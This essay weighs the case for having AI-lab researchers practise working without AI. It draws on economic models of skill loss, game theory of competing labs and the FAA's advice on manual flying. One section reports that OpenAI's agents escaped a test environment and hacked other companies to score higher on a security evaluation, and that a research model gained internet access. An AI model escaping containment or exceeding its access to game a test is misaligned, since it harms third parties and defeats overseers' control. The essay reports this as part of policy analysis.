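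Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when a worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than if the firm had never adopted AI. In their model, workers who choose their own AI use never fall into the trap, because they could always choose none. When a manager chooses, workers can fall into it if the manager has a shorter horizon than they do, or if the firm ignores some of the value their skill has to them, such as the ability to get another job. Workers who could credibly leave have more say over how the firm uses AI, so mobility also protects skill in this way.

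Some AI tools do more to replace skill than to increase its value. With these tools, people who start below a certain skill level hand over more and more work until they have no skill left, while people who start above it keep practising and reach their full potential. Someone who would have kept practising under a manager planning ten years ahead can end up losing their skill under one planning three years ahead. In a lab, the people most at risk would be junior researchers who started relying on AI before they had run many experiments of their own.

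Short horizons do more damage when the loss is hard to see. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that good AI output leads managers to conclude that AI has replaced the human skill behind it. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but its capacity for work that AI does not cover falls by 41% to 79% over 2035 to 2050. At the current pace of AI progress, dates that far ahead mean little, but the order of events probably matters, because a manager who watches output would be among the last to notice the loss.

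Caosun and Aral suggest, as one remedy, tying part of a manager's pay to how well the team can work without AI some years later. They compare this to shares that an employee receives only after staying for several years. The scheme requires testing teams without AI, and it may not change how lab managers behave if they expect AI to have transformed the job by then. In one of their examples, lost skill takes about 2.3 years to recover halfway once unaided work resumes. Over that period, the AI time horizon that METR measures would double more than seven times at its recent rate.

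### How well the models fit AI research

In Singh and colleagues' model, the AI fails only when the firm knows it can't use it, because the system is unavailable, its output fails a check, or the task is outside its range. A wrong result that looks right counts as the AI working less well. It lowers *α*, but the firm's target does not depend on *α₂*. In the model, the need to catch plausible mistakes therefore gives a lab no reason to keep people skilled, although it is one of the main reasons a lab might want to.

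This follows from the assumption that involving a weaker worker always lowers output. But a researcher who is worse than the AI at most of the job may still catch errors that the AI misses. Caosun and Aral's model allows for this, since *B* is large when spotting the AI's mistakes takes expertise. A large *B* makes AI more likely to raise output in the long run, because the worker's skill stays valuable even under heavy AI use.

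Hidden failures may also make people less careful. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), an AI sometimes delivers good work and sometimes fails. If the good work gets better while failures stay as common, people put in less effort, and total output can fall. A lab in this position would find it hard to set the right amount of practice, because it would see the AI's work improving while relying on people who were checking less to estimate how often the AI failed.

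The size of the loss matters too. In Singh and colleagues' model, the worst that can happen is that a task goes undone. A false result about a model's safety could cost a lab much more than that. Let *K* be the cost of a failure that nobody handles, relative to the revenue from the task, let *d* be the share of failures the lab notices, and let *b* be the share of the loss that the lab bears, with outsiders bearing the rest. If nothing else changes, the failure rate below which the firm stops paying for practice becomes

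0.10/(K × d × b)

If *K* = 10 and the lab notices every failure and bears the whole loss, the cutoff falls to 0.01, so the lab would pay for practice even with a very reliable AI. If the lab notices only half the failures and bears a fifth of the loss, the cutoff returns to 0.10. Practised people probably notice more failures, a benefit of practice that this calculation leaves out.

Expected values also don't show how failures cluster. A failure rate of 1% could mean that one task in a hundred goes wrong every day, or that every task stops for three or four days a year because the lab has had to withdraw its AI model. The expected-value model treats these cases the same. In the first case a few practised people could handle the failures as they came, but in the second the lab would suddenly need many. A lab that mainly expects scattered failures can keep a small practised group without slowing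 research much, unless its members are also the people whose decisions everyone else is waiting for.

Finally, the model assumes that people at or above the AI's level keep their skill whatever they do, and that the firm chooses to involve them because they raise output. Many of a lab's best judges of research may still be at or above that level. If they are already losing skill by handing over the rest of the work, the model would not show the loss until the AI had overtaken them. By then, the firm would have less reason to keep them involved.

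### If nobody will need the skill

Practice may be unnecessary if AI is about to become so good that nobody needs the skill. Both models allow for this. In Singh and colleagues' model, the firm is right to let skill fade if the failure rate is close to zero and failures cost no more than the task. In Caosun and Aral's model, full automation leaves output higher than it was without AI whenever the AI alone produces more than the worker could at full potential. They give data entry and routine letters as examples, and expect more jobs to join this group as AI improves. They also acknowledge that people may gain new skills in system design or in judging AI output that could make up for the loss of old ones.

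The usual reply is that directing AI well depends on the old skill. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get good work out of AI because they spent their careers learning what a good answer looks like and where a confident model is likely to be wrong. This does not show that future experts couldn't learn the same things by working with AI from the start. The disagreement is about *κ*, the amount people learn by checking AI work. Supervisors slowly lose the ability to supervise if *κ* is close to zero, but supervising AI may be enough practice if it is close to one.

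A lab also has to check that its AI is reliable enough before it can safely let the skill go. Tests can do much of this for code, but the lab still needs someone who can tell when the AI is wrong about whether a model is safe or an experiment answers the right question. The objection is therefore weaker for the judgement the lab would use to decide whether to trust its AI than for work a machine can check.

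Dropping practice too early is also harder to undo than keeping it too long. Rebuilding the skill may take years, with fewer people left who can teach it, whereas a lab that practises unnecessarily loses some research time and can stop at any point. That favours some practice while the answer is uncertain, even if the lab thinks it probably won't need the skill. How much research time it should give up depends on how likely it thinks it is to need the skill, and on how much of the loss from lacking it would fall on the lab itself.

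## How competition between labs changes the decision

A lab with close rivals also has to consider whether they will practise. If every lab practises for half a day a week, all slow down by roughly the same amount and none falls behind. A lab that skips practice while the others keep it up gets ahead, but its researchers get worse at catching mistakes. Much of the harm from those mistakes would fall on outsiders, including the other labs.

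### A payoff table

Suppose two equally capable labs each decide whether their researchers will practise or skip practice for the coming year. Skipping gives a lab extra research output worth *V*, whatever its rival does. If only one lab skips, it also gains a lead worth *G*, and its rival loses the same amount. Each lab that skips causes expected harm *D* through errors its people no longer catch. As before, a lab bears a share *b* of the harm from its own errors, but here it also bears the same share of the harm from its rival's, since an accident at either lab could lead both to lose customers and face stricter rules. Everyone else bears the rest.

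The table uses made-up values in arbitrary units, with *V* = 1, *G* = 4, *D* = 20 and *b* = 0.1. If both labs practise, each scores zero.

| | Lab B practises | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A practises | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: 3 |
| Lab A skips | A: 3, B: −6 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If lab A alone skips practice, it gains 1 in output and 4 from its lead but bears 2 of the harm, for a net gain of 3. Lab B loses 4 by falling behind and also bears 2 of the harm, for a net loss of 6. If both labs skip practice, neither gets a lead, and each gains 1 in output but bears 4 of the harm, for a net loss of 3.

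Lab A does better by skipping practice whether B practises (3 instead of 0) or skips (−3 instead of −6), so skipping is its dominant choice. B is in the same position, so both skip and end up worse off than if both had practised, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. People outside the two labs do worst, bearing 32 units of harm.

Skipping is dominant when

V + G > bD

and both labs would gain from an agreement to practise when 2*bD* > *V*. With the other numbers unchanged, a lab practises unprompted only if it bears more than 25% of the harm. Between 2.5% and 25%, both labs skip even though both would prefer an agreement. Below 2.5%, the labs are better off if both skip, so they have nothing to agree on, and only outside pressure would make them practise.

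Skipping also stops being dominant if the lead is small. With *G* = 0.5, a lab that skipped alone would end up at −0.5, so both would practise. In the earlier illustration, half a day of practice a week set a lab back about 11 days a year, and few customers would change supplier because of an 11-day lead. But the delay adds up over several years, and a lab that uses each model to help build the next may expect a small lead to grow.

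The rival's choice matters more if a lab loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead, perhaps because investors desert a laggard. Suppose a lab gains 0.5 by leading but still loses 4 by falling behind. Each lab then does better by matching its rival, whether the rival practises or skips. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis included stag hunts among his models of arms races, since a state may prefer restraint if it expects others to show it. Two labs in a stag hunt would both practise, even without penalties, if each were confident that the other would.

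More labs can make the problem worse. Dasdan credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the argument that if the gain from defecting is fixed and each of *N* players bears about 1/*N* of the harm, the temptation to defect grows with *N*. In the table, the two labs together bear 20% of the harm. If five labs shared that 20%, each would bear 0.8 instead of 2 when one of them skipped, and the lab that skipped would be 4.2 ahead instead of 3. The argument fails if customers and regulators blame only the lab that made the mistake, because that lab's share stays the same no matter how many rivals it has.

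### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

The payoff table treats practice as all or nothing and the labs as evenly matched. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose how careful to be, and vary the number of teams and what they know about each other. Practice fits their definition of a precaution because it slows research and makes a disaster less likely, though they did not have practice in mind.

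In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Here *s* no longer stands for skill. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

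The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than watching an equally careful rival win, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

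s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Each extra rival lowers *s*, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being careless.

Knowledge also affects the risk. The next table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
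| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second team. The leader takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead, but can take full precautions when it is far ahead.

Both patterns have exceptions. Extra teams lower the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by taking risks, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the danger can be smaller when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Greater enmity always increases the danger. With five teams that know everything about each other, halving enmity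 (*e*) reduces the risk from 67% to 45%.

The model probably overstates how much competition would discourage practice. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas a lab that has a slow quarter can catch up later. Half a day of practice a week also slows research only a little if the earlier illustration is about right, and the model predicts that labs will take more care when carelessness gains them less. Its result about knowledge is still a problem for labs that want to coordinate, because comparing progress may make them race harder if the agreement falls through. But that result concerns knowledge of capability, and a lab that published how much its researchers practised would reveal little about how close it was to a breakthrough.

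### What labs have done

People at the labs describe their position much as the payoff table shows it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone.

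A lab that pledged practice time for its researchers could break the pledge under competitive pressure, as OpenAI may have done with a pledge of computing power for safety. In July 2023, the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Competition may not have been the only reason, since the company had also been through a fight over who should run it. But the pledge did not say how much the team would get in any given year, and no outsider could check, and a pledge of practice time would have the same weakness.

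Labs have also made some commitments conditional on what rivals do. In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. dig.watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the company may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training models it could not make safe enough. The February 2026 revision separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

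Later in 2026, however, OpenAI twice slowed down without an agreement. In July, its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published that post on 18 August. Stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", although other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026).

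The second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. Practice took the same number of days each year in the earlier illustration, but the two are not equivalent. Other research could continue during the pause, so OpenAI may have lost less than 11 days of progress. But some work stayed on hold for longer after the first pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said pausing had hurt its competitive position.

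OpenAI also took on a continuing burden, which is closer to what practice would be. Automated systems now monitor its most capable models during training and evaluation, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves. The systems call in staff when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That gives the lab a selfish reason to keep some people practised, because people who understand the work will stop fewer runs unnecessarily.

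The pauses show that a leading lab will give up research time during a race, so the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fully describe how labs behave. But both pauses followed incidents that were hard to ignore. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. In the payoff table, a public accident raises *b*, since the lab responsible has to answer to customers, staff and the government. A gradual loss of skill produces no such event, such as another company finding an intruder in its systems. If a bad result gets through two years later, investigators may never connect it to practice that researchers skipped.

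Practice also has to continue every week, whereas a pause ends. Even when practice works, it gives a lab less to show than the safeguards built during a pause. The unmet superalignment pledge is therefore probably a better guide than a pause to how labs would treat practice.

Competition can sometimes push labs to adopt safety practices. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that such practices spread through recruitment. He asks new hires who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost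 always become more interested in the practice.

Amodei describes his own company's strategy, so his account is not independent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but worries that candidates name a practice because they think doing so will help them get the job. Practice time may also spread less easily this way, because it could put off recruits who dislike working without AI.

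### What a joint commitment would need

If labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, they could all agree to keep their researchers practised. Each would still gain by breaking the agreement if they competed only once, but they compete year after year, so they can respond to a rival that cheats. Dasdan reviews results showing that repeated play can sustain cooperation if players care enough about the future and can detect and punish defection well enough.

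The payoff table shows how the speed of detection matters. Suppose the labs play that game every quarter, both practise as long as neither sees the other skip, and both skip for good once one has. A cheating lab gains 3 in each quarter until its rival finds out and loses 3 in each quarter after that. If *β* is the weight a lab puts on the next quarter compared with this one, and detection takes *k* quarters, cheating doesn't pay if

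β^k ≥ 0.5

*β* has to be at least 0.5 if rivals detect cheating after one quarter, and at least 0.84 if detection takes a year. A lab that values all quarters equally but fears that the race may end therefore keeps the agreement only if it sees at least an even chance that competition will still matter when its rivals find out that it cheated. Many people at the labs expect AI to change everything within a few years, so an agreement that took two years to expose cheating might not hold.

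Labs would therefore need a common measure that quickly reveals skipped practice. The measure they have discussed most is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed it. Perplexity doesn't measure what a lab's researchers could do without the model. Hours of practice would be easier to measure than that ability, but a lab could meet a quota of hours with exercises that teach little.

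Someone would also have to check that labs keep their researchers practised. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this, since they already have the task of verifying that a lab follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas labs invite their evaluators voluntarily. In the repeated game, evaluators don't need the power to punish, because the other labs punish a lab that skips practice by skipping it themselves. The evaluators only have to report honestly to the other labs, though the host lab could forbid this unless its agreement with the evaluators guaranteed their right to report.

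The agreement also needs a rule for when a lab may withdraw. A clause that lets a lab relax whenever it judges that a rival is behaving dangerously leaves the decision to the party that gains from relaxing. A narrower rule might let a lab suspend practice only after evaluators had found a rival below the agreed amount for two quarters, and require it to resume once the rival was back at that amount. Permanent withdrawal would also harm the labs that withdrew, because their own researchers would lose skill. Research on shared resources such as fisheries supports a limited response. Dasdan cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage such resources where groups are small, boundaries are clear, monitoring is possible and sanctions are graduated. There are few enough frontier labs to meet the first condition.

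Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, is another obstacle. On 12 September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google and Anthropic. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the subscribers' argument that if rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would if they competed, consumers are harmed because they get less for their subscriptions. An agreement to set aside research hours for practice could face a similar claim, even if it slowed progress by only a few per cent.

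The subscribers do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the waiver request a ruse. Constantin points out that Europe has no equivalent body for the companies to ask, so a US waiver might not be enough.

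Practice could avoid some of this trouble because a lab may set its own working hours without asking a competitor. It could also publish them in the hope that others follow, as OpenAI did with evaluators. That might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the labs would need a government rule or an agreement with consequences for breaking it. At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The accord gives labs a government-backed place to discuss common standards, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it created no legally binding rules.

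### Human skill in the pacing proposals

In their July letter, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). The request does not mention researchers' skills. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a call to prepare for future coordination rather than to change the pace now. That preparation could reasonably include having people who can take over work from AI, since a slowdown might require labs to stop using some models for research.

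Amodei's second essay proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. None of them requires labs to keep researchers practised. The speed limit would add little practice. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but researchers would spend that time working with the previous model, which already does much of the job.

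*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes "relative to people". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be or how a lab would pass the check.

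A limit of this kind depends partly on human skill, whether or not OpenAI intended it to cover researchers' unaided work. If limits rise as people become more capable, they should also fall as people become less capable, and a lab whose staff could no longer monitor a model without help would have to wait. That would give labs a commercial reason to pay for practice. The incentive would work only if the check tested people without AI, since otherwise a better model could raise the limit while people's own skill declined.

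## Advice without a quota: manual flying at airlines

A regulator can urge companies to keep people practised and let the companies decide how much practice to require. Aviation regulators have done this for airline pilots since 2013. Pilots are in a similar position to researchers who supervise AI agents, because an autopilot flies most of each trip and pilots have to take over when it fails or does something they did not intend.

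Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, have estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90% of the time. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, cites flight recordings from three large airlines in which manual flying averaged less than five minutes per flight. In a 1998 Australian survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% of pilots said their manual flying had got worse after they moved to more automated aircraft.

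### What the regulators asked for

In January 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encourages airlines to "promote manual flight operations when appropriate", and its suggested times for practice include periods of low workload. Alerts of this type carry a notice that another action may work as well as the recommended one.

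A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), was more specific. The FAA said airline policies "should permit and encourage" manual flying, including an entire departure and arrival at least periodically. The captain should decide case by case, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advised airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying manually at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".

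ACT ARC, an airline training committee set up by the FAA, considered quotas for manual flying in *Recommendation 16-9*. Its working group wrote that it was "not aware of any current evidence to support a specific target" and that the question should be reopened if such evidence appeared. A lab that wanted to set a practice share for its researchers would also lack evidence for a specific number.

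*Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory circular, is the longest of the US documents. Its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The FAA advised that airlines "should promote and provide pilots with opportunities" to use their manual skills, both in training and on ordinary flights. It warned that policies requiring too much automation may erode those skills, and it repeated its advice against quotas.

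Europe's regulator, EASA, used weaker wording. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) revises a 2013 bulletin and carries the line "Recommendations are not mandatory" on every page. Airlines "are encouraged to consider incorporating emphasis of manual flight operations" into their training and, when feasible, into ordinary flights. FlightGlobal called very similar wording in the original bulletin "characteristically more cautious" than the FAA's. In the revision, EASA noted that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flying on normal flights, and asked airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it. EASA did not think the safety concern justified a binding directive.

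The binding US rule, section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations (*Pilots* in the eCFR, the government's online edition), requires airlines to train every pilot in manual tasks in a simulator. These include slow flight, flying without a reliable speed reading, a hand-flown departure and arrival, and recovery from a stall or an upset, meaning a dangerous attitude or speed. Pilots must repeat most of the tasks every 24 months and recovery from a bounced landing every 36. The FAA issued the rule in November 2013 but, the Flight Safety Foundation reported, did not enforce this part until March 2019, partly because many simulators lacked the data to reproduce some of the manoeuvres.

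An airline can comply with this rule even if its pilots never hand-fly a whole departure or arrival with passengers aboard. A separate rule requires pilots to have made landings within the past 90 days, but otherwise the airline and its captains largely decide how much manual flying pilots do on ordinary flights.

### Which skills fade

The FAA's 2017 alert refers airlines to a NASA simulator study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), which tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of about 17,800 flying hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach, and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

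The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. During the arrival with the autopilot on, they missed one of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet and four of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. When they flew by hand from the basic instruments, they missed five altitudes and seven speeds, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

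Partial automation sometimes led to more errors than no automation. During the missed approach, pilots flying by hand missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with some of the automatic aids on, and two with the aids off.

The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks of flying. Casner and colleagues had them navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and guides it from one step of the route to the next. They also introduced instrument faults and disabled the system that would have warned of them.

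| What went wrong | Pilots, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Did not set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 |
| Misjudged where to break off the landing by two nautical miles or more | 7 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing | 6 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 12 |
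| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 |
| Followed a faulty speed reading until the stall warning went off | 15 |

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation exercise without an error. All of them had trained extensively in this kind of navigation early in their careers, but none still practised it.

The pilots usually noticed that an instrument was wrong. All of them remarked on the faulty altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. The faulty speed reading affected every speed indicator on board, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the problem. If researchers lose skill in the same way, they might still notice that an AI's result looks odd but be unable to trace the cause.

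Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Some of the mental tasks may have been harder to begin with. Other studies suggest that hand control fades too. RASG-PA describes one by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who chose 126 airline pilots at random and had each fly a simulated approach using basic instruments. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Among the long-haul pilots, recent practice and time since flight school seemed to matter more than total experience.

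Pilots may also be poor judges of their own skill. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) describes a study of 30 pilots, about three-quarters of whom said they often practised flying on basic instruments. Their average grades on five simulated manoeuvres were well below the FAA's standard for airline pilots. Anthropic's survey could have missed a decline for the same reason.

Practice does not always help, either. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. In its 2022 circular, the FAA cautioned that many standard hand-flown exercises are so familiar to pilots that they may not measure underlying skill. It recommended surprises and complete tasks, such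 as a hand-flown approach from 20 miles out, because the last few miles alone test little of a pilot's planning. An AI researcher would also gain less from repeating a familiar experiment by hand than from designing a new one or tracking down an unexplained result.

People might also keep their skills by closely following what the automation does, which would correspond to a high *κ* in Bauer's formula. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew by hand from basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings.

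The researchers think these pilots may have lost the habit of following the flight. But they measured attention and performance on the same day, so the pilots may only have been distracted that day. The researchers also doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes reporting that rusty pilots' flying skill returned to as much as 75% of proficiency within five minutes of practice. This supports the Anthropic engineer who thought lost skills would come back if needed. But a pilot whose autopilot disconnects near the ground does not have five minutes to practise, and the finding provides little evidence about skills as complicated as designing an experiment.

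### Whether the FAA could tell

Three years after the first alert, the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying manually more often. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) audited how the FAA supervised pilots' use of automation. The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. They concluded that the FAA had no method to find out how often pilots flew by hand, and had not checked whether its alert had led airlines to offer more opportunities to do so. Nobody had tested FAA officials' estimate of 90% automation against industry-wide data.

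Most of the airlines did not know either, since only two of the nine analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how long a pilot had to fly manually. One pilot who conducted tests on the FAA's behalf said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test to reduce the risk of a mistake, so passing did not prove that a pilot could fly without it.

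Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. The auditors noted that this appeared to follow the FAA's recommendation. But the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments, so the policy gave them almost no opportunity to practise.

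The Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots had enough chances to keep up their manual skills. The FAA agreed and replied that its 2013 training rule already dealt with this. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training was enough.

Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Airliners record when the autopilot is on, so an airline can measure manual flying without setting a quota, and two of the nine were already analysing such data. A lab could log practice hours in the same way. Neither record would show whether the practice worked. To find that out, the airline or lab would have to test people without the automation.

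### Why airlines hold pilots back

Airlines have several reasons to prefer the autopilot, including saving fuel and keeping passengers comfortable. Above 29,000 feet, they have to use it so that aircraft can fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, which lets more of them fly at heights where they burn less fuel. In IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), a survey of 5,650 pilots by the airlines' trade association, one pilot named passenger comfort as a condition of manual flying.

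Workload is a more serious reason. When one pilot flies by hand, both have less attention to spare for monitoring and radio calls. Of those who answered, 82% said that manual flying affected how the crew worked together. Many said they avoided flying by hand in bad weather, in busy airspace or when tired. An airline that limits manual flying at such times may be protecting its passengers.

Pilots also worry that flight data will be used against them. Airlines run programmes that flag flights on which an aircraft went outside set limits, for example by approaching too fast, which is more likely when a pilot flies by hand. Several pilots told IATA that their airlines used these records to punish people. One wrote that the manuals appeared to favour manual flying, but that the airline's safety culture discouraged it. Others mentioned warning letters, or wanting to avoid a call from the safety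 department. Of the 3,452 pilots who answered the question, 37% had at some time been reluctant to switch off the autopilot, for reasons that also included fatigue and lack of practice.

Only 36% of respondents said their airline allowed and supported manual flying without limits. On a separate question, 69% said their airline supported it within specific limits. About a third ranked airline policy as the top cause of declining manual skill, more than chose any other cause. More than half said they never flew an approach with the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) all switched off. Yet about four in five said practising manual flying had not become less important.

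These answers come from pilots who chose to reply, and many skipped questions, so the percentages may not hold for pilots in general, but the differences between regions are large. In Europe, 57% of respondents said their airline supported manual flying without limits, compared with 55% in North America and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. European pilots reported about as much freedom as North American ones, even though EASA's wording was more cautious than the FAA's. The airlines' habits seem to have mattered more than the strength of the advice.

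A lab could discourage practice in much the same way without banning it. If managers judge researchers by the number of experiments they finish, someone who spends Friday afternoon working by hand will look less productive than a colleague who doesn't. RASG-PA recommends that airlines accept wider variation in the flight data while pilots are practising. A lab could similarly leave practice hours out of its measures of a researcher's output.

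### What the advice has changed

No published study seems to have measured whether pilots have flown by hand more often since the 2022 circular. The FAA funded MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to survey airlines about how they had responded to the 2017 alert, but the results do not appear to be public.

The most recent evidence is a small survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant, presented it at a conference in a talk prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew manually. All the European airlines said they trained manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights, and most respondents wanted practice on ordinary flights. But respondents commented that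 many airlines still discouraged or prohibited it, and that pilots still feared showing up in the flight data. Less experienced pilots, who probably need the most practice, tended to practise least.

These are managers' descriptions of their own airlines, and the survey did not measure change over time, but it does show that the barriers IATA described in 2020 were still there five years later. According to EASA's 2025 bulletin, European policies still range from using full automation at all times, except at take-off and landing, to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height.

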